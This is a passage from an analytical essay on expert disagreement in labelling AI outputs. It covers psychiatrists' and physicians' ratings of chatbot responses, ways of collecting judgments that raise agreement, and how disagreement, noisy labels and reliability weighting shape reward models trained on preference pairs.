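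The number of raters can't explain all of the disagreement, because the psychiatrists also disagreed where their averages were close. On boundaries, the variance of the three averages is about 0.82. A's own scores have a variance of about 0.5 and C's vary less, so differences in strictness probably account for more than half of the variation. On active listening, the variance of the averages is only 0.04, yet the ICC is just 0.295. Most of the disagreement there must be about individual responses, as it is in HealthBench.

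The form of the question probably matters more. On a five-point scale for boundaries or empathy, each rater decides what counts and how much, whereas raters using a HealthBench criterion judge whether a response did a particular thing. This leaves much less room for differences in strictness, although a lenient physician can still accept a borderline answer that a strict one rejects. Borgohain and Mariathas found only slightly more disagreement on criteria whose wording called for a value judgment.

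Physicians didn't agree especially well on narrow criteria, either. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two labels drawn at random would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of the time. They actually disagreed 22% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.38. That is better than the psychiatrists' pooled alpha of 0.147 but far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

Psychiatry itself seems a less convincing explanation once agreement among its experts is compared with agreement in general medicine. Psychiatrists do disagree about diagnoses, and in field trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists agreed 71–77% of the time on whether responses to people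 in serious distress were desirable. The HealthBench physicians agreed about 78% of the time on general medicine. OpenAI's figures can't be corrected for chance because it doesn't give the share of responses that its experts called desirable, but the agreement rates in the two fields are much closer than the results of the two studies would suggest.

Disagreement rates also differed little between specialties within HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas used a language model to sort the questions into 26 specialties and compared the rates for 300 pairs of specialties. None of the differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Some specialties had few cases, so the comparisons could have missed moderate differences.

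### Would more raters help?

In Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari says that having 3, 10 or 1,000 experts makes no difference if they don't agree, because averaging their scores steers the model towards "no one's ideal at all". This is a claim about both reliability and what an average means.

More raters certainly make an average more stable. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of 1,000 such psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.997.

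Even that average might not match any psychiatrist's judgment. Suppose half of a large panel scores a response 4 for boundaries, as A might, and half scores it 2, as C might. The average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer from a mildly over-directive chatbot. Nobody on the panel thinks this definition fits the response, and adding members won't change that.

It doesn't follow that training on averages would produce a chatbot that nobody likes. Suppose a panel is evenly divided about disclaimers and scores the overall quality of three responses:

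| Response | Half the panel | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long disclaimer, little warmth | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Warm, no disclaimer | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Warm, with a one-line disclaimer | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The response with the one-line disclaimer has the highest average score because all the raters think it is good, though it is nobody's ideal. If the compromise had been muddled, and both halves of the raters had scored it 2, it would have come last. Averaging can find a compromise that raters approve of, as long as they have scored it.

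The greater danger is that an average hides disagreement. A response that everyone scores 3 and one that splits the panel evenly between 1 and 5 both average 3, although half the panel might consider the second unacceptable. Developers can avoid this by keeping the individual ratings, which also makes a larger panel more useful. Three psychiatrists are too few to show whether a pattern of ratings reflects a shared outlook or one person's personality, but with 100, researchers could see whether the same psychiatrists agree with each other across many responses.

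After presenting their study at a psychiatric conference, Jafari and colleagues polled more than 100 psychiatrists, who split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. The researchers take this as the study's result on a larger scale. But an even split could come from two firm schools of thought or from psychiatrists who found the question hard and largely guessed. To tell which, the researchers would have to ask the same psychiatrists to judge many responses, some of them twice.

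#### Strictness in preference pairs

Many of the differences that Jafari and colleagues emphasise would disappear if a developer turned each psychiatrist's scores into preferences, because a constant difference in strictness cancels out when the same person scores both responses in a pair. They report, for instance, that psychiatrist A gave higher scores than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and lower scores in 15%.

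This also holds when strictness varies by factor. C can be much stricter than A on boundaries and more lenient on harm, and both differences cancel when C compares two responses. Only disagreement about which response is better remains. For example, B might prefer a warm reply without a disclaimer, while C prefers a colder reply with one. Jafari and colleagues publish only absolute-agreement ICCs, which count differences in strictness as disagreement, so it isn't clear how often their psychiatrists would have preferred different responses.

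Using pairs loses most of the information in the strictest rater's scores. If C gives 92% of responses a 2 for boundaries, then about 85% of randomly chosen pairs (0.92 × 0.92) are ties between two 2s. A reward model trained on boundary preferences would learn almost entirely from A and B, and would learn almost nothing of C's view that nearly all the responses were inadequate. In that case, strictness is a professional standard, and removing it as if it were a quirk of the rater loses information that a developer might want.

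### Mental health criteria that raters agree on

Clinicians can agree fairly well about suicide risk under the right conditions. In VERA-MH, a safety test from the mental health company Spring Health, clinicians rate a chatbot in simulated conversations with a user who may be suicidal. They rate it on five dimensions, including whether it notices the risk and whether it guides the user to human help.

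In an early trial described in *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 clinicians gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. Agreement ranged from 36% on whether the chatbot took appropriate action to 48% on whether it detected risk. The clinicians had received little training, and the differences between some response options weren't clear.

For a later trial, the team revised the rubric and gave clinicians a form with 30 specific items. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, trained six clinicians to use the form and had three independently rate each of 90 conversations. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82). Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings in 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17%), compared with 57% before.

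The conditions favoured agreement, since all six clinicians worked for Spring Health, may have shared its approach to managing risk, and received general feedback after every 30 conversations. The clinicians, conversations, rubric and training had all changed since the early trial, so it isn't possible to tell which change helped most. Even so, an alpha of 0.77 on suicide risk is hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians' philosophies make agreement impossible.

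In 27.5% of these clinicians' disagreements, one chose "Best Practice" and the other chose "High Potential for Harm", the best and worst ratings. The scoring rule can produce this split from one small difference, even when the clinicians share the same philosophy. The most serious fault determines the rating for a whole dimension, so a clinician who overlooks a single direct question about suicidal thoughts in a 4,000-word conversation could choose the worst rating instead of the best.

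The rubric also settles some of the questions that divided the psychiatrists. In VERA-MH, a chatbot that never reminds the user that it is an AI is "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". A clinician who shares A's views and one who shares C's could both apply that rule without resolving their dispute, because the rubric's writers have already decided how much a missing reminder matters.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria for judging responses to users with delusions or hallucinations. Two raters applied the criteria to 64 responses and reached a kappa of 0.80. Neither rater had clinical training, and the researchers had already refined the criteria that caused poor agreement on three practice cases. The result is therefore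 better evidence that the criteria are clear than that psychiatrists agree about psychosis.

One of the seven criteria counts it as a fault if a chatbot challenges or questions a delusion, because this might lead the user to look for more reasons to believe it. Yet Reese and colleagues also cite guidelines that advise clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs. Another criterion counts any actionable advice other than suggesting professional help as a fault, and another counts encouraging the user to continue the conversation as one.

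OpenAI, which also worked with clinicians, has published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to answer someone who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. In the example, ChatGPT plainly tells the person that no aircraft can do this, suggests breathing and grounding exercises, recommends professional help, and invites them to keep talking. Reese and colleagues also require a recommendation of professional help, but the response would fail at least three of their seven criteria. Two raters could therefore agree that the response challenges the delusion but reach opposite verdicts on its safety because they had been given different rubrics.

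## Can the way judgments are collected raise agreement?

Developers can raise agreement by changing how they collect judgments, though sometimes for reasons that should worry them. They can ask an expert to choose between two outputs, say what is wrong with one, or fix it. They can also rewrite the instructions, break a broad question into smaller ones, let raters discuss their answers, or train them. Each of these methods can raise agreement.

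### Four ways to use a designer's time

*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), a study at Apple, compared four formats for collecting judgments. In it, 21 designers with between 2 and more than 30 years of experience judged web pages that a language model had written from short descriptions. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each format, so the four datasets took the same amount of designers' time. Together the datasets contain 1,460 annotations.

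| Format | What the designer did | How it became a preference pair | Annotations | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Chose the better of two screens | Chosen screen beats the other | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Commenting | Typed a list of criticisms of one screen | A language model rewrote the page to follow the comments; new screen beats original | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketching | Marked areas of one screen and commented on each | As for commenting, but the model also saw which code each comment referred to | 181 | 63.6% |
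| Revising | Edited one screen in design software | Edited screen beats original | 64 | 76.1% |

Sketching helps because a comment such as "make this text larger" is ambiguous by itself. When the designer draws a box, the software finds the page element it overlaps most and gives the language model the code for that element. Comments without a box were twice as long and often more general. A model may be unable to act on a general comment, such as one saying that a screen has a poor information hierarchy.

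For the last column, six members of the research team, all specialists in human-computer interaction, chose the better screen in a sample of pairs. They didn't know which format a pair came from or which screen was supposed to be better. They agreed with the designers at about the rate expected by chance on ranked pairs, and far more often on revised pairs. But each revision took designers 3.45 minutes, about as long as 17 rankings at their rate of 4.8 a minute.

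### Less noise or easier pairs?

Wu and colleagues take the high agreement on revisions as a sign that giving designers more control reduces noise in the labels. But the formats also produced different pairs of screens. For each description, the language model generated 32 screens, and an automatic scorer kept the best eight. Designers ranking two of these often had to choose between similar screens with different flaws. Revised pairs should be easier to judge, because one screen is a professional's improved version of the other.

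The labels are also assigned differently. A ranking records one designer's opinion, and another designer might rank the screens the other way. In a revised pair, the edited screen is always labelled better before anyone compares the two. The 76.1% therefore measures how often researchers thought an edit had improved the screen.

A simple model can estimate how much each difference could matter. If every edit is a real improvement and any expert recognises it 76.1% of the time, as the researchers did, two experts ranking these pairs independently would agree on 0.761² + 0.239², or about 64% of them. About 14 of the 27 points between ranking and revising would then come from easier pairs. The other 13 would come from a real reduction in noise, because the labels no longer depend on a designer's fallible comparison. The exact split is unreliable, since some edits probably made screens worse.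 A direct test would be to have new designers rank the original and edited screens without knowing which is which.

Another weakness is that the judges belonged to the team that had developed the formats. They could probably recognise many revised pairs anyway, because these showed two nearly identical screens with one visible fix rather than two separate designs. The instructions also differed. If both screens in a ranked pair were poor, designers had to pick the better starting point for repairs, while the researchers picked the better design.

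Chance could also explain some of the smaller gaps. The researchers made 695 ratings, probably around 170 per format, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points. The difference between comments and sketches may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between rankings and revisions is too large to dismiss.

### What the trained models learned

A reward model may learn little from easy pairs, so we can't tell from agreement alone which format is most useful. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model on each format's pairs and used it to fine-tune the language model that had written the pages. The same six researchers made 405 blind comparisons between screens from the four resulting models, the original model, and a version tuned with an existing reward model that used no designer feedback.

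The version trained on sketches did best, and the one trained on revisions also beat the original model. Training on comments or rankings either didn't improve the model or made it slightly worse. The version trained on rankings did worst, even though rankings made up 1,063 of the 1,460 annotations.

Wu and colleagues think sketches beat revisions because there were nearly three times as many of them, which made up for their noisier labels. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training on only 64 sketches. Any two versions were also compared only about 27 times, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Even if the explanation is wrong, the comparison is useful to a developer who pays designers by the hour, because each format took the same amount of designers' time.

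These results are better evidence for sketches and revisions than the agreement rates are, but they come from the same six judges and don't show that designers agree more when they edit. Suppose the total price is hard to find on a checkout page. One designer might highlight it in colour, and another might move it to an emptier part of the screen. Both edited pages are labelled as better than the original, so the two labels don't conflict, but the designers might well disagree if they ranked each other's fixes.

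Wu and colleagues call this "agreeing to disagree" and see it as an advantage, since a design problem often has several good solutions. That is true if either solution will do. But a developer who needs to know which is better hasn't asked the designers, so the reward model gets no direct information about it.

### Clearer instructions and smaller questions

Some disagreement comes from badly explained tasks. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) hired experts to compare pairs of AI answers about images. Three experts judged each pair, marking each answer as correct or incorrect, then choosing the better one or calling a tie. In pilot runs, some raters objected to details they couldn't confirm from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Another difficulty was answers that were true but said almost nothing, such as a "detailed"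 caption saying only that the image was a photo of a person.

Yasunaga and colleagues told raters to ignore minor or debatable errors and to count major omissions as errors. All three raters then agreed about correctness 75% of the time, up from 61%. The rate of "non-disagreement" on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75. They don't define this term, but it probably means that no two raters preferred opposite answers. If so, three people choosing at random between the two answers and a tie would score 0.56, so the original instructions produced only slightly more agreement than chance.

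The two changes probably worked in different ways. A rater who had accepted the empty caption may have taken "correct" literally, and the rule about omissions clarified what the researchers meant by it. The rule about minor errors instead narrows the question. Raters may still think small errors matter, but they can no longer record that view. This is no loss if the developer only wants to catch serious errors.

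Yes-or-no questions also leave less room for interpretation. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators looking for anti-autistic language in sentences agreed most when they used a binary label and least when they made comparisons. This is a concern for reward modelling, which relies heavily on comparisons.

Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google (2026) report a much larger improvement. They built RubricsTree, an automatic judge for health chatbots that replaces broad ratings with more than 100 yes-or-no checks and applies only those relevant to the user's question. They measured how well RubricsTree and an older automatic judge, which used general principles, each matched a panel of six experts. RubricsTree had an ICC of 0.876 and a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.291 and 0.431 for the older judge.

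These figures compare a language model with experts, so they don't show whether experts agree with one another more on small questions. The HealthBench physicians also answered yes-or-no questions and still disagreed in about 22% of cases.

Splitting a judgment into smaller questions can also move a disagreement to a later step. Two psychiatrists may agree that a reply lacks a disclaimer but disagree about how much this matters. RubricsTree settles how much each check matters by dividing the weight equally at each branch of its list of checks, so the experts could agree on every check without any of them endorsing the final score.

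### Agreement after discussion

In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), three annotators who had PhDs or were studying for one ranked AI-written research reports in groups of two to four. Working independently, they agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed the cases where they had differed, agreement rose to about 85%. The researchers discarded any case the annotators still couldn't settle.

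Discussion can improve labels for long reports. If only one annotator notices that a report cites a source that doesn't exist, the others will probably change their rankings when she tells them. But three matching votes after a discussion are weaker evidence than three from people who worked alone.

Suppose three annotators each pick the better of two reports 80% of the time when judging alone, and their mistakes are unrelated. If all three choose the same report, the odds that they are right are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1. If two of them instead defer to whoever speaks first, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as for a single annotator. The dataset would contain three identical votes in both cases. Real discussions probably fall somewhere in between, and a developer can't work out where from a final agreement rate of 85%.

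Liu and colleagues report both figures. The 63% is the better guide to how often a new annotator would agree with one of the three, and a developer who keeps only the final labels can't calculate it.

Discussion can correct annotators' mistakes, but it can also erase distinctions they had drawn. In the study of anti-autistic language, half of the annotators, working alone, labelled certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic. When the group labelled the same sentences together, it called them all explicitly anti-autistic. The annotators may have persuaded one another, and one later asked for a way to change earlier labels. But they also felt less confident in a group about saying that a sentence was not ableist, which suggests that some of the new agreement came from social pressure.

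### Training raters to follow a rule

Developers can go further and teach raters how to choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A preference model here is an assumption about what people respond to when they compare two things. If a learning algorithm is based on the wrong assumption, it will misinterpret people's labels. The researchers tried to change how people chose, whereas the usual remedy is to change the assumption.

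Their participants watched a van drive across a grid. Moves subtracted points, coins added points, and reaching the destination added 50. Participants compared two short routes, such as one that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination and one that gets closer without picking up anything. The first route has the higher score so far, but the second may have the higher possible final score because the van can still reach the destination while losing few points.

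Three groups of ten people chose between pairs of paths. One group learned to prefer the path with the higher score so far, and another learned to prefer the one with the higher possible final score. Both practised on examples, where the software told them whether each choice was correct under their rule. They then labelled new pairs without feedback, but the question still named the rule. The third group, a control, got no such training and was asked only "Which path do you prefer?"

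| Rule | Choices that fit the rule, control group | Choices that fit the rule, trained group | Trained group's own agreement with the rule (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher score so far | 53.7% | 75.5% | 4.2 |
| Higher possible final score | 68.8% | 75.4% | 6.3 |

The trained groups followed the two rules about equally often, but one group agreed with its rule much less. People can evidently learn to label by a standard they only partly accept, and no one can tell this from their labels.

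Even a small change in the question's wording affected people's choices. In a separate experiment without this training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and another "Which path do you prefer?" Choices fit the score-so-far rule 65.2% of the time in the first group and 54.8% in the second.

The study doesn't measure agreement between raters, because people in the same group labelled different pairs. But raters who follow the same rule more closely will presumably agree with one another more often. A developer who saw only the higher agreement might conclude that the raters had become more reliable, when they had actually adopted the developer's standard.

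Closer conformity didn't always produce a better reward either. Training people on the possible-final-score rule led to better learned rewards, but training them on the score-so-far rule gave comparatively poor results. The researchers attribute the poor results mainly to which routes people had compared, and adding 50 artificial pairs of a missing type improved the results.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing what those people want. This aim is easier to defend in a game, where everyone learns the scoring system beforehand. Nobody can give a therapist the correct scoring system for empathy, so a rule for choosing between two replies will often reflect somebody's view of good therapy.

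### Misunderstanding and conformity

Whether raters should be trained to agree depends on why the developer hired them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own views to new cases from raters whose judgments count as independent evidence. Training raters until they agree makes sense if a company has already decided how its chatbot should handle disclaimers and needs people to apply that policy. But if it hired psychiatrists to find out what the policy should be, the same training would remove the independent judgment it hired them for.

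The distinction also helps with individual corrections. A rater may change her label because she had misunderstood the question or missed a fact, in which case she can still be judging by her own standard. She may also change it to conform, while still preferring the other output. The new label is the same in both cases, so a developer has to collect more than the label to tell them apart.

One inexpensive method is to save every rater's first label and ask for a short reason whenever she changes it. If she changes it because she hadn't noticed that a source was invented, the new label is probably better. If she changes it because the other raters felt strongly, the developer should keep the first label too. Developers can also ask raters how far they agree with the instructions, as the researchers did in the van experiment.

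## What does disagreement do to a trained reward model?

Suppose raters repeatedly choose between a reply with a disclaimer (A) and a warmer reply without one (B), and 60% of their labels favour A. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits these labels best when it predicts a 60% chance that a rater will choose A. Solving the formula for the difference between the two rewards gives:

rA − rB = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

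Very different groups of raters could produce these same fitted rewards. Every rater might prefer A but tick the wrong box 40% of the time. Or the raters might make no mistakes, with 60% always wanting a disclaimer and 40% never wanting one.

A policy that maximises this reward always produces A, even if A's reward is only slightly higher. If the raters disagreed only because some were careless, A is the reply they all wanted. But if they are split between two firm views, 40% of them always get the reply they reject.

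Developers usually penalise the policy for moving too far from the original model. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the best policy under this penalty writes them in a ratio of exp(0.41/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. A then makes up 60% of replies when β is 1 and 98% when β is 0.1, a common setting.

Taking a majority vote before training makes the reward more one-sided. If three raters drawn from the two schools vote on each pair, A wins the vote about 65% of the time and the gap grows to 0.61. With 25 raters, A wins about 85% of the time and the gap is 1.7. Although the developer has paid for more opinions, the reward model reflects the minority's view less than it did with one rater per pair.

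### Raters who label more than others

Standard training sums the error over all labels, so raters who give more labels have more influence. Suppose four physicians prefer short answers and label 100 pairs each, while a fifth prefers long answers and labels 600. Long answers win 60% of the labels, so the reward model scores them 0.41 higher, even though four of the five physicians prefer short ones.

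The developer can correct this by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels its rater gave. Short answers then get 80% of the weight and lead by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. But a rater who labelled three pairs in a hurry now counts as much as one who labelled 600, so capping the influence of prolific raters may be better than equalising everyone's.

### Does agreement between raters limit accuracy?

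Researchers often say that a model can't be more accurate than the rate at which humans agree. This is wrong under the simplest assumptions. Suppose each pair has an underlying right answer, and each rater independently gives it with probability a. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives:

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For the deep-research experts' 71.4% agreement, a is about 0.83, so a perfect model would match one expert 83% of the time. The 92% given earlier for the majority of three follows because a majority is right whenever at least two of its members are:

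a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.92

The two experts agree with each other less often than either agrees with the perfect model, because each comparison between them includes two people's mistakes. If the best model's mistakes are unrelated to the experts', its score of 65.7% means that it chooses the right answer only 69% of the time. It would then have plenty of room for improvement, even though its score looks close to a limit of 71.4%.

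Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to test whether annotator agreement limits model performance. Two noisy annotators labelled 1,000 training items between them, and a simple model learned from those labels. On new items, the annotators' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with the annotators averaged 0.35. The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the less likely one. The model could also exceed the annotators' agreement when they applied different thresholds. The paper also cites a 2017 review that found 20 real systems with accuracy above human agreement.

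The simulated model lost this advantage when it lacked information that strongly influenced the annotators. This is a realistic problem with expert labels. If a physician rejects an answer because of a drug interaction that the reward model can't detect, the model can't reproduce her choice however many labels it trains on.

The 83% and 92% figures are also calculated assuming that all pairs are equally hard. If the experts were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, the limit really would be 71.4%.

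How often all three raters agree can sometimes show which assumption fits better. *TripScore* (2025), a travel-planning project, applies the same model to raters who chose among three labels, with pairs agreeing 71.7% of the time. The model estimates that each rater is 84% accurate and predicts that all three will agree on about 59% of items, which matches the observed rate. If raters had been unanimous on some items and guessed on the rest, the rate would have been about 62%. This check doesn't work with only two labels, because pairwise agreement then determines how often all three agree.

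Raters may also make the same mistakes. If they all tend to overrate long answers, they will agree more often without being right more often. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that a model's agreement with human labels is a lower bound on its true accuracy if, when the humans are wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat their mistake. A reward model trained on those humans' labels could easily fail to meet this condition.

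Finally, there may be no single right answer. If one group, 83% of raters, always preferred one response and the other 17% always preferred the alternative, two raters picked at random would also agree 71.4% of the time. A single reward could then satisfy at most 83% of raters, and "accuracy" would mean matching the larger group's preferences. A model given each person's group could satisfy everyone.

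### Confident rewards for contested pairs

A well-fitted reward model should at least give contested pairs smaller reward gaps than pairs everyone agrees on. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) checked this on two datasets with several labels per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as contested if annotators chose different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested. In a hand-checked sample, most disagreements involved length, format, taste or an ambiguous request, and errors in the responses played a part in only 14% to 24%.

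Some of the Bradley-Terry reward models trained on MultiPref used the majority label for each pair, and others used every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability that each reward model gave to the response it scored higher.

| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on every label |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody chose the other response | 0.786 | 0.669 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 |
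| Contested | 0.798 | 0.663 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 |

The model trained on majority labels was as confident about pairs that annotators disagreed on as about pairs they agreed on, and slightly more confident when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses. This is partly expected, because a majority label removes the evidence of a split.

Training on every label made the model less confident about all pairs but still didn't separate contested pairs from agreed ones. A prediction of 0.66 is sensible for a contested pair but much too low for an agreed one. The model had learned roughly how often annotators disagree overall, but not on which pairs.

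Each row is based on 74 to 178 test pairs, so the small differences between agreed and contested pairs may be due to chance. On HelpSteer2, the reward model trained on majority labels was slightly less confident about contested pairs (0.722) than agreed ones (0.751). Neither result suggests that a developer could use the size of the reward gap to identify contested pairs.

### What wrong labels do

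Random labelling mistakes shrink reward gaps before they reverse them. Suppose 90% of raters prefer A, which gives a reward gap of 2.2. If 20% of labels are accidentally flipped, A wins 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), and the gap falls by more than half, to 1.05. A still scores higher, so a test that checks only the ranking would show no change.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25% of training labels with random ones, which lowered a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 80.4%. With 50% random labels, accuracy was still 75.7%. The drops look small partly because random labels are often correct by chance.

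In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs from a public Anthropic dataset. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. A developer who monitored only accuracy could miss most of this decline.

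Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu swapped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the smaller model's preferences flipped on 40% of pairs, close to the 44% that flipped when half of all labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% with the largest gaps flipped only 23%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that raters disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, so real mistakes are probably more like the small-gap swaps.

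Wu tested how such a reward might affect a policy by having a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and having each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on clean labels then graded the picks. When half of the training labels had been swapped, the picks were no better than random, yet that reward model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. It was relying partly on length, whose correlation with reward had risen from 0.16 to 0.39.

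The "clean" labels in this experiment were far from perfect. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the labels in the same dataset with the choices of eight highly rated reward models. More than 25% of labels differed from the choices of most of these models, and 7% differed from the choices of all eight.

The reward models could be wrong too, so Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 pairs. When all eight models and at least two of the three people rejected the original label, it was a plain mistake in 64% of cases. When the three people disagreed, only 2% of cases were plain mistakes, and nearly all the rest came from subjective questions, different criteria or different thresholds for a good answer. A label is therefore a reasonable candidate for correction when almost everyone rejects it, but usually not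 when people split.

Raters may be poor at catching wrong labels. Wu asked 50 crowdworkers to choose between two AI responses and then explain their choice, but on some trials the explanation page showed the response they had rejected instead. They missed the switch 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in that response. Experts might do better on subjects they know well, but a plausible written reason doesn't prove that the label records what the rater wanted.

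### Removing inconsistent raters

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out inconsistent raters, an obvious remedy for carelessness, flipped the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result doesn't show that the new verdicts were better.

The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 crowdworkers rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median into a consistent half and an inconsistent half. They then repeatedly drew five raters and labelled a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed the labels of 11.

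The 18.6% seems to combine both comparisons, since 17 + 11 is 28, or 18.7% of the 150 prompts. Removing the inconsistent raters alone flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, or 11.3%. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary prompts, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline ones, where a small shift in ratings can change the verdict.

The study's definition of inconsistency is a more serious problem. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A rater with a ratio near 1 counts as inconsistent, because their scores vary about as much within a theme as across themes.

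But the measure may penalise some of the most discerning raters, because Li and colleagues generated the prompts within each theme to range from benign to clearly dangerous. A rater who judged every prompt on its details could give scores from 10 to 90 within each theme and have a ratio near 1, while a rater who went by theme alone, giving every self-harm prompt 90 and every privacy prompt 30, would have a ratio of 0.

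The filter also made the dataset stricter, because the consistent half of the raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as evidence that unstable judgments tend to be permissive, but it could equally mean that permissive raters distinguish more between prompts on the same theme. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether filtering would improve one.

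Their evidence from repeated items is much easier to interpret. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, and no professional standard explains that variation. A developer has better grounds for removing a rater as careless when the rater contradicts themselves on identical items than when their scores vary across different ones.

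### Weighting raters by reliability

Instead of removing raters, a developer can estimate how reliable each one is while training the model. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, do this for methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The idea also works for reward models. Write p for the probability that the current model gives to the rater's choice, and η for her estimated reliability. The probability that her label is correct is:

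w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

Suppose the model gives a rater's choice a probability of 0.2. If her reliability is 0.9, w is 0.69, and training still favours her choice. If her reliability is 0.6, w is 0.27, and training mostly reverses her label by giving the opposite choice a weight of 0.73. After each round, her reliability becomes the average w of all her labels.

Discarding these labels generally improved results on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic test of general chatbot answers, across four training methods and two base models, with gains of up to 7.0 percentage points. That is a substantial improvement if the discarded labels were mistakes. But the method assumes each pair has one true preference, and a test with a single automatic judge wouldn't show whether some group of people had become worse off.

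The main objection to reliability weighting is that it can silence a coherent minority. Return to the two schools, where 60% of raters always choose A and 40% always choose B. Suppose everyone starts with a reliability of 0.8 and the model refits completely in each round:

| Round | Estimated chance that a minority label is correct | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60% |
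| 1 | 0.73 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 94% |

By the third round, training mostly counts the minority's labels as votes for A. By the fourth, the model predicts that nearly all raters prefer A, although none of them has changed her mind. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training would have kept the prediction at 60%.

Real schools of thought overlap more than this. A psychiatrist who disagrees with her colleagues only about disclaimers would still be rated highly reliable overall. But as the model became more confident about disclaimers, it would increasingly treat her labels about them as mistakes.

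The same thing can happen when there is a right answer and the majority misses it. If only one of three physicians recognises a dangerous drug interaction, her low agreement with the others will make her look unreliable. Developers hire specialists partly for knowledge that other raters lack, so this problem may be worse for expert labels than for crowdworkers' labels.

#### Inverting a rater

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, go further and allow a rater's trust value to be negative. They multiply the reward gap by the rater's trust value, α, before applying the Bradley-Terry formula:

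P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(rA − rB)))

When two options differ in reward by 1, a trust value of 1 gives the usual probability of 0.73 that the rater chooses the one with the higher reward. A trust value of 0 gives 0.5, so the rater's labels have no effect on the reward. A value of −1 gives 0.27, so each of her choices counts as evidence for the other option.

Reversing a rater's labels is useful if she has misread the form and marked the worse answer every time, because it recovers preferences that discarding her labels would lose. On simulated robot-control tasks with noisy or deliberately hostile raters, the method learned good behaviour in cases where treating all raters equally failed. Hosseini and colleagues didn't test it on language models.

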